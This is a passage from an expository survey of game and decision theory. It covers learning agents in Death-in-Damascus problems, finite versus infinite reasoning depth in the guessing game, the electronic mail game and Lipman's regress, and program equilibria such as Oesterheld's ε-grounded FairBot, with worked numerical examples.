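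Softmax agents often do better. Bell and colleagues tested them on a version where survival is worth 10, death in Damascus 0, and death in Aleppo 5. The best policy, and the only ratifiable one, is to go to Aleppo with probability 2/3. The agents reliably converged to it when the temperature fell slowly enough. The temperature after n rounds was n^(−α), and the share of runs that converged, plotted against α, had a kink at 0.5 that the researchers think is real.

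In their Repellor Problem, even softmax agents that cool slowly fail to converge. There are three actions, and the expected reward from each is the probability of the next action in the cycle, plus a bonus. The bonus exists only when all three probabilities are above 1/4, and is proportional to the action's own probability. When the three actions are equally likely, the bonus is about five times that probability. The uniform policy is the only ratifiable one, but any action that the agent starts to favour earns a larger bonus, so the agent favours it more. Once the policy is far enough from uniform, the bonus disappears and the agent favours each action in turn. Bell and colleagues prove that, under conditions that cover softmax agents whose temperature falls to zero, the policy almost surely never converges. Smaller steps don't help, for the same reason that damping can't stabilise a fixed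 point with a slope above 1.

The share of rounds in which the agent takes each action might converge even when the policy doesn't. This is a weaker requirement, like Fisher's condition on averages. Bell and colleagues consider agents that settle on one favourite action at a time and whose exploration fades away. They show that if several actions have positive long-run shares, each must be equally good when the agent always takes it. In the ordinary Damascus problem, both cities meet this condition, because always going to either one is fatal. In the version with a better death in Aleppo, always going there yields 5 and always going to Damascus yields 0, so such an agent can't visit both with positive long-run shares.

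There may be no stable shares. In loss-averse rock-paper-scissors, a win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −10, and the opponent plays each move with the same probability as the agent. In five runs, ε-greedy agents oscillated between the moves with longer and longer periods. Bell and colleagues conjecture that neither the shares of these agents nor the policies of slowly cooling softmax agents converge in this game, but haven't proved it.

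All these results concern agents that assign values to actions. Bell and colleagues note that most earlier studies had agents assign values directly to policies, and usually found that the agents converged to the policy with the highest evidential expected utility. An agent that converges to this policy learns to take one box in Newcomb's problem.

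## Why a large finite depth can differ from the infinite case, 1987 to 1995

Skyrms's players can simulate each other's deliberation because both start from known credences and follow known rules. Without a shared starting point, such simulation leads to the regress that Binmore (1987) made famous among game theorists in *Modeling Rational Players*. As Cubitt and Sugden (2014) summarise his model in *Common reasoning in games*, each player is a Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer) that tries to simulate the other machines' reasoning before it chooses. The other machines do the same, so the simulation never ends. Binmore concluded that perfect rationality is "an unattainable ideal".

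A machine that has to act must stop simulating at some depth, so it needs a rule for when to stop and an assumption about the machine it has not simulated. Neither follows from the instruction to reply as well as possible to the others, so any stopping rule is a further assumption about rationality. What the machine assumes about its opponent can also be false. A machine that runs three levels treats its opponent as one that runs two, but a copy would also run three.

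Cubitt and Sugden avoid the regress by giving the players explicit premises and rules of inference instead of simulations. Common reasoning can then show that a strategy is permissible, that it is impermissible, or neither. In the last case, the players draw no conclusion about the strategy, much as a revision theorist declares nothing valid when the starting guesses disagree.

### Two thirds of the average

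The guessing game shows what happens if players stop simulating early. Each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two thirds of the average wins. If a player expects the others to average x, her best reply is about F(x) = 2x/3. The only fixed point is 0, and nested simulation approaches it from any starting guess.

| Depth | From guess 50 | From guess 100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
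| 0 | 50 | 100 |
| 1 | 33.3 | 66.7 |
| 2 | 22.2 | 44.4 |
| 3 | 14.8 | 29.6 |
| 4 | 9.9 | 19.8 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 1.7 |

This F is a contraction with c = 2/3, so the influence of the guess shrinks by a third at each level. But at depth 2, changing the guess from 50 to 100 moves the answer by about 22. With a guess of 50, the answer takes ten levels to fall below 1.

Nagel (1995), in *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, ran the game with groups of 15 to 18 people, who sat far apart in a classroom. Each group played four rounds, each with a prize of 20 Deutschmarks (about $13). After every round she wrote all the numbers, the average and the target on the blackboard. The target was half the average for 48 subjects, two thirds for 67, and four thirds for 51.

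In the first round of the two-thirds game, the average choice was 36.7. No one chose 0, in this game or in the one with a target of half the average, and only 6% chose numbers below 10. To estimate depths, Nagel took 50 as the starting guess and set an interval around the answer at each depth. In the two-thirds game, choices from 30 to 37 count as depth 1 and choices from 20 to 25 as depth 2. Almost half of all choices fell into these two intervals, and few fell between them. In every version of the game, only 6% to 10% of choices were at depth 3 or beyond.

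The estimates depend on the starting guess. When the target is half the average, someone who picks 25 could have reasoned one level from 50 or two levels from 100. Starting from 100 matches the textbook argument, which rules out numbers above 50 because the target can't exceed 50, then numbers above 25, and so on. Nagel used other targets partly to distinguish these starting points. When the target is four thirds of the average, every level from a guess of 100 gives 100 again, so starting from 100 can't explain the clusters she found at other numbers.

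The four-thirds game also has an equilibrium at 0, but a repelling one. Starting from 50, the outputs are 66.7, 88.9 and then 100, the highest number allowed, so nested simulation reaches its limit in three levels. Most subjects also reached 100 in later rounds, with 59% choosing it in the third round and 68% in the fourth.

In the two-thirds game, the median choice in each group had fallen to between 3 and 10 by the fourth round. The choices fell mainly because the starting guess did. Nagel found that the subjects had not learned to reason more deeply. Measured from the previous round's average, the most common depth was still 2, with 31% of choices in the second round and 48% in the fourth. In effect, the group carried out the iteration publicly, a couple of levels per round.

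Nagel doubts that subjects computed best replies after the first round. She prefers a simpler account, in which people whose number was too high relative to the previous average go relatively lower next time, and vice versa. About 73% of the adjustments fitted this pattern.

### The electronic mail game

In the guessing game, a deep enough simulation gets as close to the limit as one likes. Rubinstein (1989), in *The Electronic Mail Game*, describes a situation where no finite number of levels comes close to the infinite case. His players exchange e-mails that can get lost. Morris and Shin (1996), in *Approximate Common Knowledge and Co-ordination*, use messengers instead, following an older problem in computer science.

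Two generals are camped on hills above an enemy. They win only if the enemy is unprepared and both attack. The first general knows whether the enemy is prepared. If it isn't, he sends a message to the second general, who sends a confirmation, which the first general confirms in turn, and so on until a message gets lost. Suppose the enemy is prepared with probability 0.01 and each message gets lost with probability 0.001. If the enemy is unprepared, the payoffs are as follows, with the first general's listed first:

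| | Second general attacks | Second general stays |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First general attacks | 1, 1 | −10, 0 |
| First general stays | 0, −10 | 0, 0 |

If the enemy is prepared, any general who attacks gets −10 and any who stays gets 0.

If it were common knowledge that the enemy was unprepared (both generals know it, both know that both know it, and so on without end), both attacking would be an equilibrium. Both staying would also be an equilibrium, but a worse one for both generals. In that case, a general should attack if he is at least 10/11 sure that the other will.

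With the messages, the generals never attack. The argument goes up one message at a time:

1. The first general stays if he knows that the enemy is prepared.
2. A second general who has received nothing thinks the enemy is prepared with probability 0.01/(0.01 + 0.99 × 0.001), or 0.91. Attacking is worth at most 0.09 − 9.1, so he stays.
3. A first general who has sent one message and received no reply knows that either his message or the confirmation got lost. The message had to arrive before the confirmation could get lost, so the first possibility is slightly more likely, at 1/(2 − 0.001), or 0.50025. In that case the second general stays, by step 2. Attacking is worth at most about 0.5 − 5, so the first general stays.
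4. A second general who has sent one confirmation and received no reply is in the same position. With probability just above one half, the first general never got the confirmation and stays, by step 3. So the second general stays too.

The same reasoning applies after 5 messages or 5,000. The precise probabilities hardly matter. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof*, the chance that there is nothing to report is 0.51, and step 2 then works however unreliable the messages are. The result also holds with more realistic timing and with more than two players, according to the abstract of *Faulty Communication*.

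After many confirmations, both generals know that the enemy is unprepared, know that they both know, and so on for many levels. Yet they still stay, as they would after no messages at all. Because this holds at every finite number of levels, staying is also the limit of their behaviour as the number grows. Staying is an equilibrium under common knowledge, so the limit satisfies the equation of the infinite case. But a comparison of payoffs would select attacking, which no finite number of levels produces. The limit of finite-depth behaviour can therefore differ from the solution selected in the infinite case.

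The number of confirmations works like the depth of a nested simulation. The innermost level is the second general who has heard nothing. His answer is not an arbitrary guess, since he has good reason to stay, but it passes up through every level undiminished. Each general gives slightly more than half his credence to the level below, and with these payoffs that is enough to make him copy it. (Programs that stop simulating at random avoid this because no copy can tell which level it is on.)

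### How close is close to common knowledge?

Morris and Shin trace the paradox to a poor measure of closeness. Suppose the first general sends one message and the second sends no confirmation. The first general is then 99.9% sure his message arrived, which is more than the 10/11 he needs to attack. There is now an equilibrium in which the first general attacks whenever the enemy is unprepared and the second attacks whenever he receives the message. They attack together with probability 0.99 × 0.999, or about 0.989.

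Requiring more confirmations makes a joint attack less likely. If the generals agree in advance to stop after K messages, they can attack together only if all K arrive, which has probability 0.99 × 0.999ᴷ. That is 0.98 for ten messages and 0.36 for a thousand, and it falls towards zero as K grows. The general who sends the last message doesn't expect a reply, so he isn't worried when none comes, but every earlier message requires a reply.

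Common p-belief is the measure that works. An event is common p-belief if every player gives it a probability of at least p, every player gives a probability of at least p that the others do too, and so on at every further level. It has as many levels as common knowledge but allows some doubt at each. When the single message arrives, it is common 0.999-belief that the enemy is unprepared. With unlimited confirmations, that fact is not common p-belief for any p of one half or more, however many messages get through.

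Morris and Shin report a general result that goes back to Monderer and Samet. It applies to games with finitely many actions and to equilibria in which each player would strictly lose by deviating. If such an equilibrium exists when the payoffs are common knowledge, it remains an equilibrium when the payoffs are common p-belief, for some p below 1. So the discontinuity disappears if one approaches the infinite case by reducing the doubt at every level instead of by adding levels.

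The payoffs also matter. Suppose a general who stays while the other attacks an unprepared enemy also gets −10. Attacking is then worthwhile at any probability above 10/21, or 0.476. If the first general gets no reply, he is 49.975% sure that his message arrived, so he attacks and step 3 of the argument fails. With these payoffs, there is an equilibrium in which the generals attack together with probability at least 0.89, whatever system of messages they use.

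The generals could also coordinate if they were able to commit beforehand to a plan in which the first attacks whenever the enemy is unprepared and the second attacks after any message. Even with unlimited confirmations, this plan succeeds with probability 0.989. It isn't an equilibrium of the original game, because a first general who receives no confirmation would rather not attack. Functional decision theory also reaches its answer in the twin Prisoner's Dilemma by comparing whole policies instead of replying to one level at a time.

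Delay can have the same effect as loss. In another of Morris and Shin's examples, the message always arrives, either at once or after ε seconds, with equal probability. The generals have no common clock, and each loses heavily for every moment that he attacks alone. If the second general plans to attack y seconds after receiving the message, the first does best to attack y + ε seconds after sending it. If the first plans to attack x seconds after sending it, the second does best to attack x seconds after receiving it. These replies give

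x = y + ε and y = x,

which have no solution. Each round of replies adds ε to the waiting time, and in the only equilibrium neither general ever attacks. If they didn't mind attacking alone for ε seconds, they could simply attack as soon as each had the news.

The discontinuity returns when there is a continuum of actions. Suppose the generals want to meet somewhere on Main Street, which runs from an open-air bar at 0 to a restaurant at 1. They prefer the bar in dry weather and the restaurant in wet weather. One of them sees the weather, while the other has only a forecast, which is wrong with probability ε. Each general's best choice is the probability-weighted average of the places where the other might be. So if one general's places for dry and wet weather are a distance g apart, the other's best reply has places (1 − 2ε)g apart. In equilibrium, g must be zero even if the forecast is almost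 always right, so both generals ignore the weather and always meet at the same spot.

For ε = 0.01, nested simulation from the ideal arrangement (0 when dry, 1 when wet) gives the following places:

| Depth | Dry | Wet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| Limit | 0.5 | 0.5 |

With a perfect forecast, every row would repeat the first, so the order of the limits matters. The generals use the weather at every depth if ε goes to zero first, but never use it if the depth goes to infinity first.

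### Deciding how to decide

A regress can arise for a single agent too. If working out the best action takes a lot of effort, the agent needs a good procedure for choosing an action. Finding a good procedure also takes a lot of effort, so the agent needs a procedure for choosing procedures, and so on. Economists who assume that an agent with limited rationality uses the best procedure seem to contradict themselves, because an agent that can't find the best action presumably can't find the best procedure either.

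Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, set out to remove this contradiction. Suppose an agent can choose between an action that pays $100 and one that pays nothing if a given 500-digit number is prime and $200 if it isn't. The agent knows this rule but not what it implies, so it is uncertain about the payoff. It could run a calculation or buy a book of algorithms, but it may not know how long the calculation would take or whether the book would help. Each way of resolving the uncertainty adds a new uncertainty, which the agent could also try to resolve in various ways.

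D₀ is the set of actions, D₁ adds procedures for choosing an action, D₂ adds procedures for choosing among those, and so on. Lipman looks for a fixed point, a set of options that this process no longer enlarges. The sets only grow, so they can't oscillate like the man in Damascus.

The collection of all the finite levels is not, in general, a fixed point. For example, a procedure might begin with a calculation that has infinitely many possible results and, if the result is n, then investigate the agent's uncertainty about level n. This procedure takes only two steps, but it belongs to no finite level because it refers to all of them. It becomes a further option once all the finite levels are available.

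The problem is that continuity fails, as it did for the agent in the first section that does half as much as it expects to do. The set of procedures available at infinite depth is larger than the limit of the sets available at finite depths. Lipman contrasts this with Mertens and Zamir's hierarchies of beliefs about beliefs, where a probability distribution over the whole hierarchy is determined by its restrictions to finite levels.

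Lipman therefore continues the process through the infinite ordinals, as the revision theorists did, adding a level ω, then ω + 1, and so on. He proves that the process eventually reaches a fixed point. How long this takes depends on how many different histories a single procedure can produce. The finite levels are not enough because a procedure with infinitely many histories can refer to a different level in each. At a high enough ordinal level, no procedure has enough histories to do this. If each calculation returns a finite string of symbols and draws on finitely many levels, the first uncountable ordinal is high enough.

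The proof needs a limit on how much one calculation can reveal. If every function of the agent's uncertainty counted as a calculation, there would be at least as many procedures as sets of possible states. There are always more such sets than states, so no set of states could represent all the uncertainty about the procedures, and there would be no fixed point.

At the fixed point, the model includes every option the agent has for resolving its uncertainty, and all of its uncertainty about those options. The only remaining assumption is that the agent picks the option that seems best to it. The economist can therefore assume that the agent chooses optimally, given its perceptions, without denying that its rationality is limited. Those perceptions may be badly wrong, and no procedure can resolve the agent's uncertainty about that same procedure.

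Lipman proves that the fixed point exists, but he doesn't show how to construct it or how to derive an agent's perceptions from the facts of its problem. The economist works through the levels, while the agent just takes the option that looks best. So Lipman answers the charge that such models are inconsistent, but he doesn't give Binmore's machines a way to finish their simulations.

Lipman shows that the finite levels together suffice, without the infinite ordinals, if every calculation has finitely many possible results and there are finite bounds on the number of steps in a procedure and on the number of levels a calculation can draw on. Any physical computer plausibly meets these conditions.

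### Is finite depth a model or an approximation?

One response to these results is that finite depth is the realistic model and the limit only an idealisation. Nagel's experiment supports this as a claim about people. In the first round of the two-thirds game, the target was about 24.5, close to the depth-two answer of 22.2. A player who reasoned all the way to 0 would have done worse than one who stopped after two levels. Predicting or beating such a group requires knowing where people start their reasoning and how many levels they go.

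This doesn't make a short simulation the right answer to a decision equation. If all the players are copies that stop at depth two, each guesses 22.2 because it expects the others to average 33.3, but they actually average 22.2. A copy that knew this would guess 14.8. The limit is the only answer a copy would keep after learning that all the others had chosen it too.

Finite truncation still works in some games, despite the electronic mail game. In the guessing game, each level removes a third of the remaining error, so one can calculate in advance how many levels are needed for any desired accuracy. In the electronic mail game, the generals' confirmations remove none of the doubt at the innermost level. Rubinstein's game is a counterexample to the assumption that a large number of levels must be nearly as good as infinitely many, but that assumption was never justified without knowing how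 strongly each level depends on the one below.

Truncation is harder to defend in the Main Street example, because the iteration does converge there. At depth ten, the wet-weather meeting place is 0.91, and the last level moved it by only 0.008. An agent that stopped at that depth because its answers were barely changing would still be 0.41 from the limit.

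## Programs that simulate each other, 2004 to 2026

Binmore's machines never act, because each must first finish simulating machines that are simulating it. Later researchers wrote programs that end this regress by stopping the simulation at random. These programs are written for program games, in which each player submits a program instead of choosing an action. Each program reads the other programs' source code and outputs its player's action. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term "program equilibrium" for a Nash equilibrium of such a game.

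The usual example is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player either gives the other player 3 (cooperates) or takes 1 for itself (defects):

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Player 1 cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Player 1 defects | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Tennenholtz's program cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, both get 3, and a player who switches to anything else gets at most 1. Others had found the same program earlier, the first in 1984. Tennenholtz also proved that programs of this kind can sustain any payoffs the players could reach by acting independently, provided each player gets at least what it could secure if all the others tried to minimize its payoff. Game theorists call this kind of result a folk theorem. Here that minimum is 1, so in one equilibrium, one player always cooperates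 and the other cooperates 60% of the time, with payoffs of 1.8 and 3.4.

These equilibria are fragile, because a single extra space in one program's code makes both programs defect. In *Robust program equilibrium*, Oesterheld (2018) therefore looked for a program that responds to its opponent's behavior rather than its exact code.

The obvious program to try runs the opponent's program, with its own code as input, and copies the output. It cooperates with a program that always cooperates and defects against one that always defects. But when it meets a copy of itself, each run starts another, so neither program ever returns an output. The decision equation doesn't determine the outcome either, because this program's F is the identity, so mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both solutions.

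### Stopping at a set depth

One remedy is to give each program a counter k along with the opponent's code. If k is 0, the program returns a fixed guess. Otherwise it runs the opponent with the counter at k − 1 and copies the output. Two such programs that start with the counter at 10 always halt. Each of the ten levels copies the guess unchanged, so both programs return it, and they cooperate if the guess is "cooperate".

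This is not an equilibrium, because a program can use the counter to distinguish the real run from a simulation. A rival could submit a program that defects when the counter is at 10 and cooperates at every lower value. The copying program simulates the rival's program with the counter at 9, where it cooperates, so the copying program also cooperates and the rival gets 4.

### Stopping at random

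Oesterheld's program, the ε-grounded FairBot, has two lines:

1. With probability ε, cooperate.
2. Otherwise, run the opponent's program against this one and copy its output.

When two of these programs meet, each run has a probability ε of ending the chain. The chain is longer than n runs only if n runs in a row fail to end it, which has probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. This goes to zero as n grows, so the programs halt with probability 1. Adding up these probabilities for n = 0, 1, 2 and so on gives the expected number of runs:

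1 + (1 − ε) + (1 − ε)² + … = 1/ε.

For ε = 0.01, that is 100 runs, of which 99 are simulations inside the player's actual program. The other player's program starts its own chain.

Whichever program ends the chain cooperates, and every program above it copies that, so both players cooperate with certainty. In terms of the decision equation, a FairBot whose opponent cooperates with probability p cooperates with probability

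F(p) = ε + (1 − ε)p.

This is a contraction with constant 1 − ε, and its only fixed point is 1. With ε = 0 it would be the identity, but even a tiny probability of stopping gives the equation a unique solution.

Random stopping also removes the counter's weakness, because a simulated opponent receives the same input as the real one and so can't behave well only when simulated.

Suppose a rival defects with probability q against the FairBot. The FairBot then defects with probability (1 − ε)q. The rival gains 1 whenever it defects and loses 3 whenever the FairBot does, so its expected payoff is

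3 + q − 3(1 − ε)q = 3 − (2 − 3ε)q.

Defecting doesn't pay as long as ε is at most 2/3.

| ε | Payoff from always defecting | Payoff from defecting half the time | Expected runs when two FairBots meet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 1.03 | 2.015 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 1.3 | 2.15 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 2.75 | 2 |
| 2/3 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 3.7 | 3.35 | 1.1 |

*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) gives the same threshold for these payoffs. The two players don't need to use the same ε. One can even use ε = 0, the naive simulator, since the other program will end the chain.

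### Is the simulation wasteful?

Filan, in the podcast interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), objects that for small ε the programs go back and forth many times without gaining anything. The forum post *A failed solution to open-source game theory* also criticizes the long run times. The table suggests that long run times are often avoidable, because ε = 0.5 supports cooperation with two runs on average. A small ε is necessary only when cooperation is barely worthwhile. If cooperating gave the other player 1.01 instead of 3, ε could be at most 0.0099, and the programs would need at least 101 runs on average.

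Oesterheld replies that the programs don't have to carry out the nested calls. A compiler could draw the depth at random once, take the action of the program that stops there, and then apply each program's reaction the right number of times. For two FairBots every reaction is to copy, so the compiler could immediately return "cooperate". But this works only if the compiler can recognise how the opponent's program is built. If the opponent is a large neural network, there may be no shortcut, and running it one hundred times could take a lot of compute.

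Other programs try to prove something about the opponent instead of running it. One cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation would imply the opponent's. The proof is easy against an ε-grounded FairBot, because the FairBot cooperates whenever the proving program does, either outright or by copying, so both cooperate. Oesterheld shows that the FairBot also cooperates with two more kinds of proof-based program, one of them under a condition on ε. This is good evidence that the FairBot is robust, since the programs come from different researchers and work in very different ways. Tennenholtz's program defects against all of them.

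### What if the first line says "defect"?

If both programs defect with probability ε and otherwise copy, F(p) becomes (1 − ε)p, whose only fixed point is 0, so both programs always defect. The grounding action, here defection, plays the same role as the starting guess and alone determines the outcome.

When one program would end the chain of simulations by cooperating and the other by defecting, the result depends on which is more likely to do so first. Suppose the first program has ε = 0.01.

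| ε of the program that grounds in defection | First program cooperates | Second program cooperates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.001 | 91.0% | 90.9% |
| 0.01 | 50.3% | 49.7% |
| 0.1 | 9.2% | 8.3% |

Making both stopping probabilities smaller doesn't remove this dependence. If they shrink in proportion, the chance of cooperation approaches the first program's stopping probability divided by their sum, so different ratios give different limits.

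The players' incentives favour grounding in cooperation. Two programs that ground in defection get 1 each, but they are not in equilibrium when ε is below 2/3. With ε = 0.01, either player could get 2.97 by switching to a program that always cooperates, because the other program would copy it 99% of the time. If both programs ground in cooperation, neither player can gain by switching. A milder remedy is to make the program slightly more generous than its opponent. If a program that grounds in defection also cooperates in response to one in ten simulated defections, two copies with ε = 0.01 cooperate about 91% of the time.

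Proof-based programs are similarly sensitive to which outcome they try to prove. As Oesterheld explains in Filan's interview, two programs that cooperate if they can prove the other cooperates will both cooperate. By the same logic, two programs that defect if they can prove the other defects will both defect, so the programmer has to make the program try the good outcome first.

### Cooperating with a program that always cooperates

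The FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, getting 3 when it could safely defect and get 4. Filan finds this troubling because most things an agent meets are not strategic. His example is a water bottle, which will not retaliate.

Oesterheld's first answer is that an unconditional cooperator may be part of a strategy. A player could choose at random from a hierarchy of programs:

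- Program 0 always cooperates.
- Program 1 cooperates if its opponent would cooperate with program 0.
- Program 2 cooperates if its opponent would cooperate with program 1, and so on.

An opponent that meets program 0 may therefore be inside a simulation run by program 1. Suppose the player chooses program k with probability ε(1 − ε)ᵏ. An opponent that defects against program k gains 1 if the player chose k, but loses 3 if the player chose k + 1, which is 1 − ε times as likely. Defecting is worthwhile only if 1 > 3(1 − ε), that is, if ε > 2/3, which is the same condition as for the FairBot. In the hierarchy, the randomness is in the player's choice of program rather than in the program's run.

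This answer is convincing only when the opponent's author plausibly thought of such a scheme. Oesterheld accepts that in a real tournament one should mostly exploit unconditional cooperators, and he imagines that perhaps 30% of the entries would do nothing useful.

His second answer is that the problem is hard to fix. The program needs to know whether the opponent would still cooperate if the program defected. A simulation can't easily test this, because a version of the program that defects is a different program, and the opponent may react to the difference. Unlike a repeated game, a program game has no earlier round in which the program could defect and see how the opponent responds.

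The proof-based program PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove that the opponent cooperates with it and that the opponent defects with probability at least θ against a program that always defects. The second condition excludes unconditional cooperators, but Oesterheld shows that it can also wrongly exclude an ε-grounded FairBot. This FairBot defects against a program that always defects with probability only 1 − ε, so PrudentBot defects against it if θ is higher than 1 − ε.

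Some entries in a public tournament in 2013 were far from this theory. Contestants submitted Scheme functions that received the opponent's source code and returned "cooperate" or "defect". The example entry in the announcement, *Prisoner's Dilemma (with visible source code) Tournament*, is program 1 of the hierarchy. It cooperates if the opponent would cooperate with a particular unconditional cooperator. There were 21 entries. The top three, with 39, 38 and 36 points, all ignored the opponent's code and acted at random, and the winner was biased towards defecting. Defecting at random would have lost points against an ε-grounded FairBot with a small ε, which defects almost as often as its opponent does. The result therefore depended on which programs were entered, and it is no evidence against the ε-grounded FairBot, which Oesterheld published five years later.

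### Strategies from repeated games

The FairBot resembles tit for tat, a strategy for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. The FairBot's innermost run corresponds to the first round, and the player's real action corresponds to the last. Oesterheld generalises this to other two-player games. The program plays a strategy's opening move with probability ε, and otherwise simulates the opponent and plays the strategy's response to the simulated move.

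The FairBot inherits properties of tit for tat. For example, a constant defector can exploit tit for tat only in the first round. Similarly, a constant defector gets 1 + 3ε against the FairBot, which gets 1 − ε, so the FairBot falls behind by only 4ε.

But the program sees only one earlier move, the opponent's. So it can't play "win-stay, lose-switch", which also depends on the player's own last move, or grim trigger, which defects forever after a single defection and therefore requires the whole history. Oesterheld points out that running more simulations at each level could bring back the infinite regress.

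In *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024), a shared device shows two agents a simulation of their own encounter before they act. A single simulation would not help, because agents who see one know that they are real and that their choice can no longer influence the other agent, so they defect. In the recursive version, the simulated agents also have access to the device, as do the agents they watch. Each time the device is used, there is a small probability p, say 1%, that it runs no simulation. A pair that gets no simulation acts at once. Each pair above it watches all the simulations below, and so sees the whole history, before acting. Only the real pair's actions determine the payoffs.

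Kovarik and colleagues prove that this is strategically equivalent to an infinitely repeated game. The reason is that exactly k levels of simulation occur with probability p(1 − p)ᵏ. The real agents then see k earlier outcomes, as they would in round k + 1 of a repeated game. If uₖ is what a player would get in round k, the expected real payoff is

p[u₁ + (1 − p)u₂ + (1 − p)²u₃ + …].

Apart from the factor p, this is the payoff of a repeated game in which each round counts 1 − p times as much as the one before.

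Grim trigger then supports cooperation. With p = 0.01 and the payoffs above, an agent that defects gains 1 in the current round but loses 2 in every later round. The later rounds together weigh 99 times as much as the current one, so the total loss is 198. But grim trigger can also support extortion. Kovarik and colleagues mention a threat that forces one agent to always cooperate, even though the other defects whenever the number of simulations below them is divisible by 10. With p = 0.01, this happens about 10.5% of the time. The other agent's expected payoff is then about 3.10 and the victim's about 2.69, which is still more than the victim would get from mutual defection.

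Kovarik and colleagues show that limiting the number of simulations makes the setting equivalent to a finitely repeated game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, agents that see the maximum number of simulations know they are real and defect. Agents that see one fewer can't influence those agents by cooperating, so they defect too, and the same reasoning applies down to the innermost pair. Cooperation is an equilibrium when there is no limit, but under any finite limit all the agents defect. As in the electronic mail game, adding levels doesn't bring the agents any closer to the better outcome of the infinite case.

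### Three or more players

With three players, it is natural to simulate both opponents and punish whoever defects. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, show that such programs usually never halt. Each one stops with probability ε and otherwise starts two more. The chance f(t) that the tree of simulations ends within t levels satisfies

f(0) = ε and f(t + 1) = ε + (1 − ε)f(t)².

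The corresponding equation, x = ε + (1 − ε)x², has two solutions, 1 and ε/(1 − ε). For ε below 1/2, the iteration starts below the smaller solution and converges to it. With ε = 0.01, the programs halt only about 1% of the time. Both solutions satisfy the equation, but only the smaller one is the probability of halting, so the fixed-point reading is not enough here and the limit reading is correct.

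In some games it is enough to simulate one opponent chosen at random. Suppose each of three players can give 1 to everyone, including itself, or keep 2. Each program cooperates with probability ε and otherwise copies a randomly chosen opponent. If a rival defects with probability q, each of the other two defects with probability p, where

p = ½(1 − ε)q + ½(1 − ε)p,

because it simulates either the rival or the third player. This gives p = q(1 − ε)/(1 + ε). The rival gains q and loses 2p, so defecting doesn't pay if ε is at most 1/3.

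This fails when players must punish a particular player. In another example, players 2 and 3 can each give everyone 3 or take 8 for themselves. Player 1 can only transfer 3 from one of them to the other. If player 2 defects, it gains 5. It loses only 3 if player 3 defects in retaliation, so player 1 must also take 3 from player 2 to make defecting unprofitable. But a player 1 that simulates only player 2 and sees a defection can't tell whether player 2 defected first or was punishing player 3.

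Cooper and colleagues solve both problems by having each program determine its depth before it simulates anything. Each program receives an endless list of random numbers between 0 and 1. Its depth, T, is how many numbers come before the first one below ε. If T is 0, the program acts immediately. Otherwise it runs all the programs, including itself, on shortened versions of the list, with the first number removed, then the first two, and so on up to the first T. For example, if ε is 0.01 and the list begins 0.7, 0.4, 0.005, T is 2. Removing one number gives simulations of depth 1, and removing two gives simulations of depth 0. Each simulation has a smaller depth than the program that runs it, so the process ends.

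The number of runs still grows very quickly if each program repeats the work of the others. With three players and T = 10, one program makes over a million runs. Most are duplicates, since there are only three distinct simulations at each depth. If the program stores the results, 30 simulations are enough, and the expected running time is finite.

If all players share the same list of random numbers, they simulate the same imaginary repeated game. Cooper and colleagues prove a full folk theorem for this case: the programs can sustain any payoffs the players could reach together, as long as each player gets strictly more than the minimum the others could force on it. The programs must be able to punish players who use private random numbers, because simulating a player can't reveal which private numbers it will actually draw.

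Oesterheld acknowledges in the interview that this requires more coordination than the original FairBot does. The players need a shared source of randomness, and if they choose different values of ε, the programs still halt but no longer correspond to an ordinary repeated game. He also has mixed feelings about folk theorems, because they allow many bad equilibria along with the good ones.

### When the players' simulations disagree

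Without a shared list, each program simulates the others using its own random numbers, so two programs can get different results for whether a third player defected. These differences do no harm if each player's payoff is a sum of separate effects of the players' actions, as in the game with transfers, because then only the overall probability of each punishment matters. Cooper and colleagues prove a folk theorem for such games. In the example, a player who defects with probability q gains 5q and loses 6q(1 − ε), so cooperation is an equilibrium for ε below 1/6.

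Whether programs share random numbers does matter when players have to punish at the same time. In Cooper and colleagues' main example, three pirates divide 30 gold pieces. If all cooperate, each gets 10. If pirate 1 defects, he gets 14, unless both of the others have hired lawyers, in which case everyone gets 9. Suppose he uses private random numbers to defect with probability 3/4, in a way that makes all the simulations in any one opponent's program agree. Each opponent then detects a defection with probability 3/4, independently of what he really does and of what the other detects. Both hire lawyers only 9/16 of the time, so pirate 1 averages 10.75. If they punish him by defecting instead, he averages about 10.66. Either way, he gets more than the 10 he would get by cooperating.

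More simulations can sometimes make up for the lack of shared randomness. In a trust game, player 1 has $3 and can keep it or send it to player 2. Sending doubles it to $6, and player 2 can either keep everything or return $4. Let player 2's program keep everything with probability q. If player 1 simulates it once and sends the money only if the simulation is fair, player 2 expects

(1 − q)(2 + 4q),

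which is $2.25 at q = 1/4, so some greed pays. If player 1 simulates twice and requires both simulations to be fair, player 2 expects

(1 − q)²(2 + 4q) = 2 − 6q² + 4q³,

which is never more than $2. Complete fairness is then an equilibrium. Player 1 can take two independent samples without starting a regress because player 2's program doesn't simulate anyone.

This method can't help the pirates. Cooper and colleagues prove that programs that use one another only through simulation can't sustain full cooperation among the pirates without shared randomness, as long as no program can punish by refusing to halt. Each program simulates to a random depth, so a program can choose to cooperate when its own depth is below t and defect otherwise. The other programs detect this only when their depth is at least t + 1.

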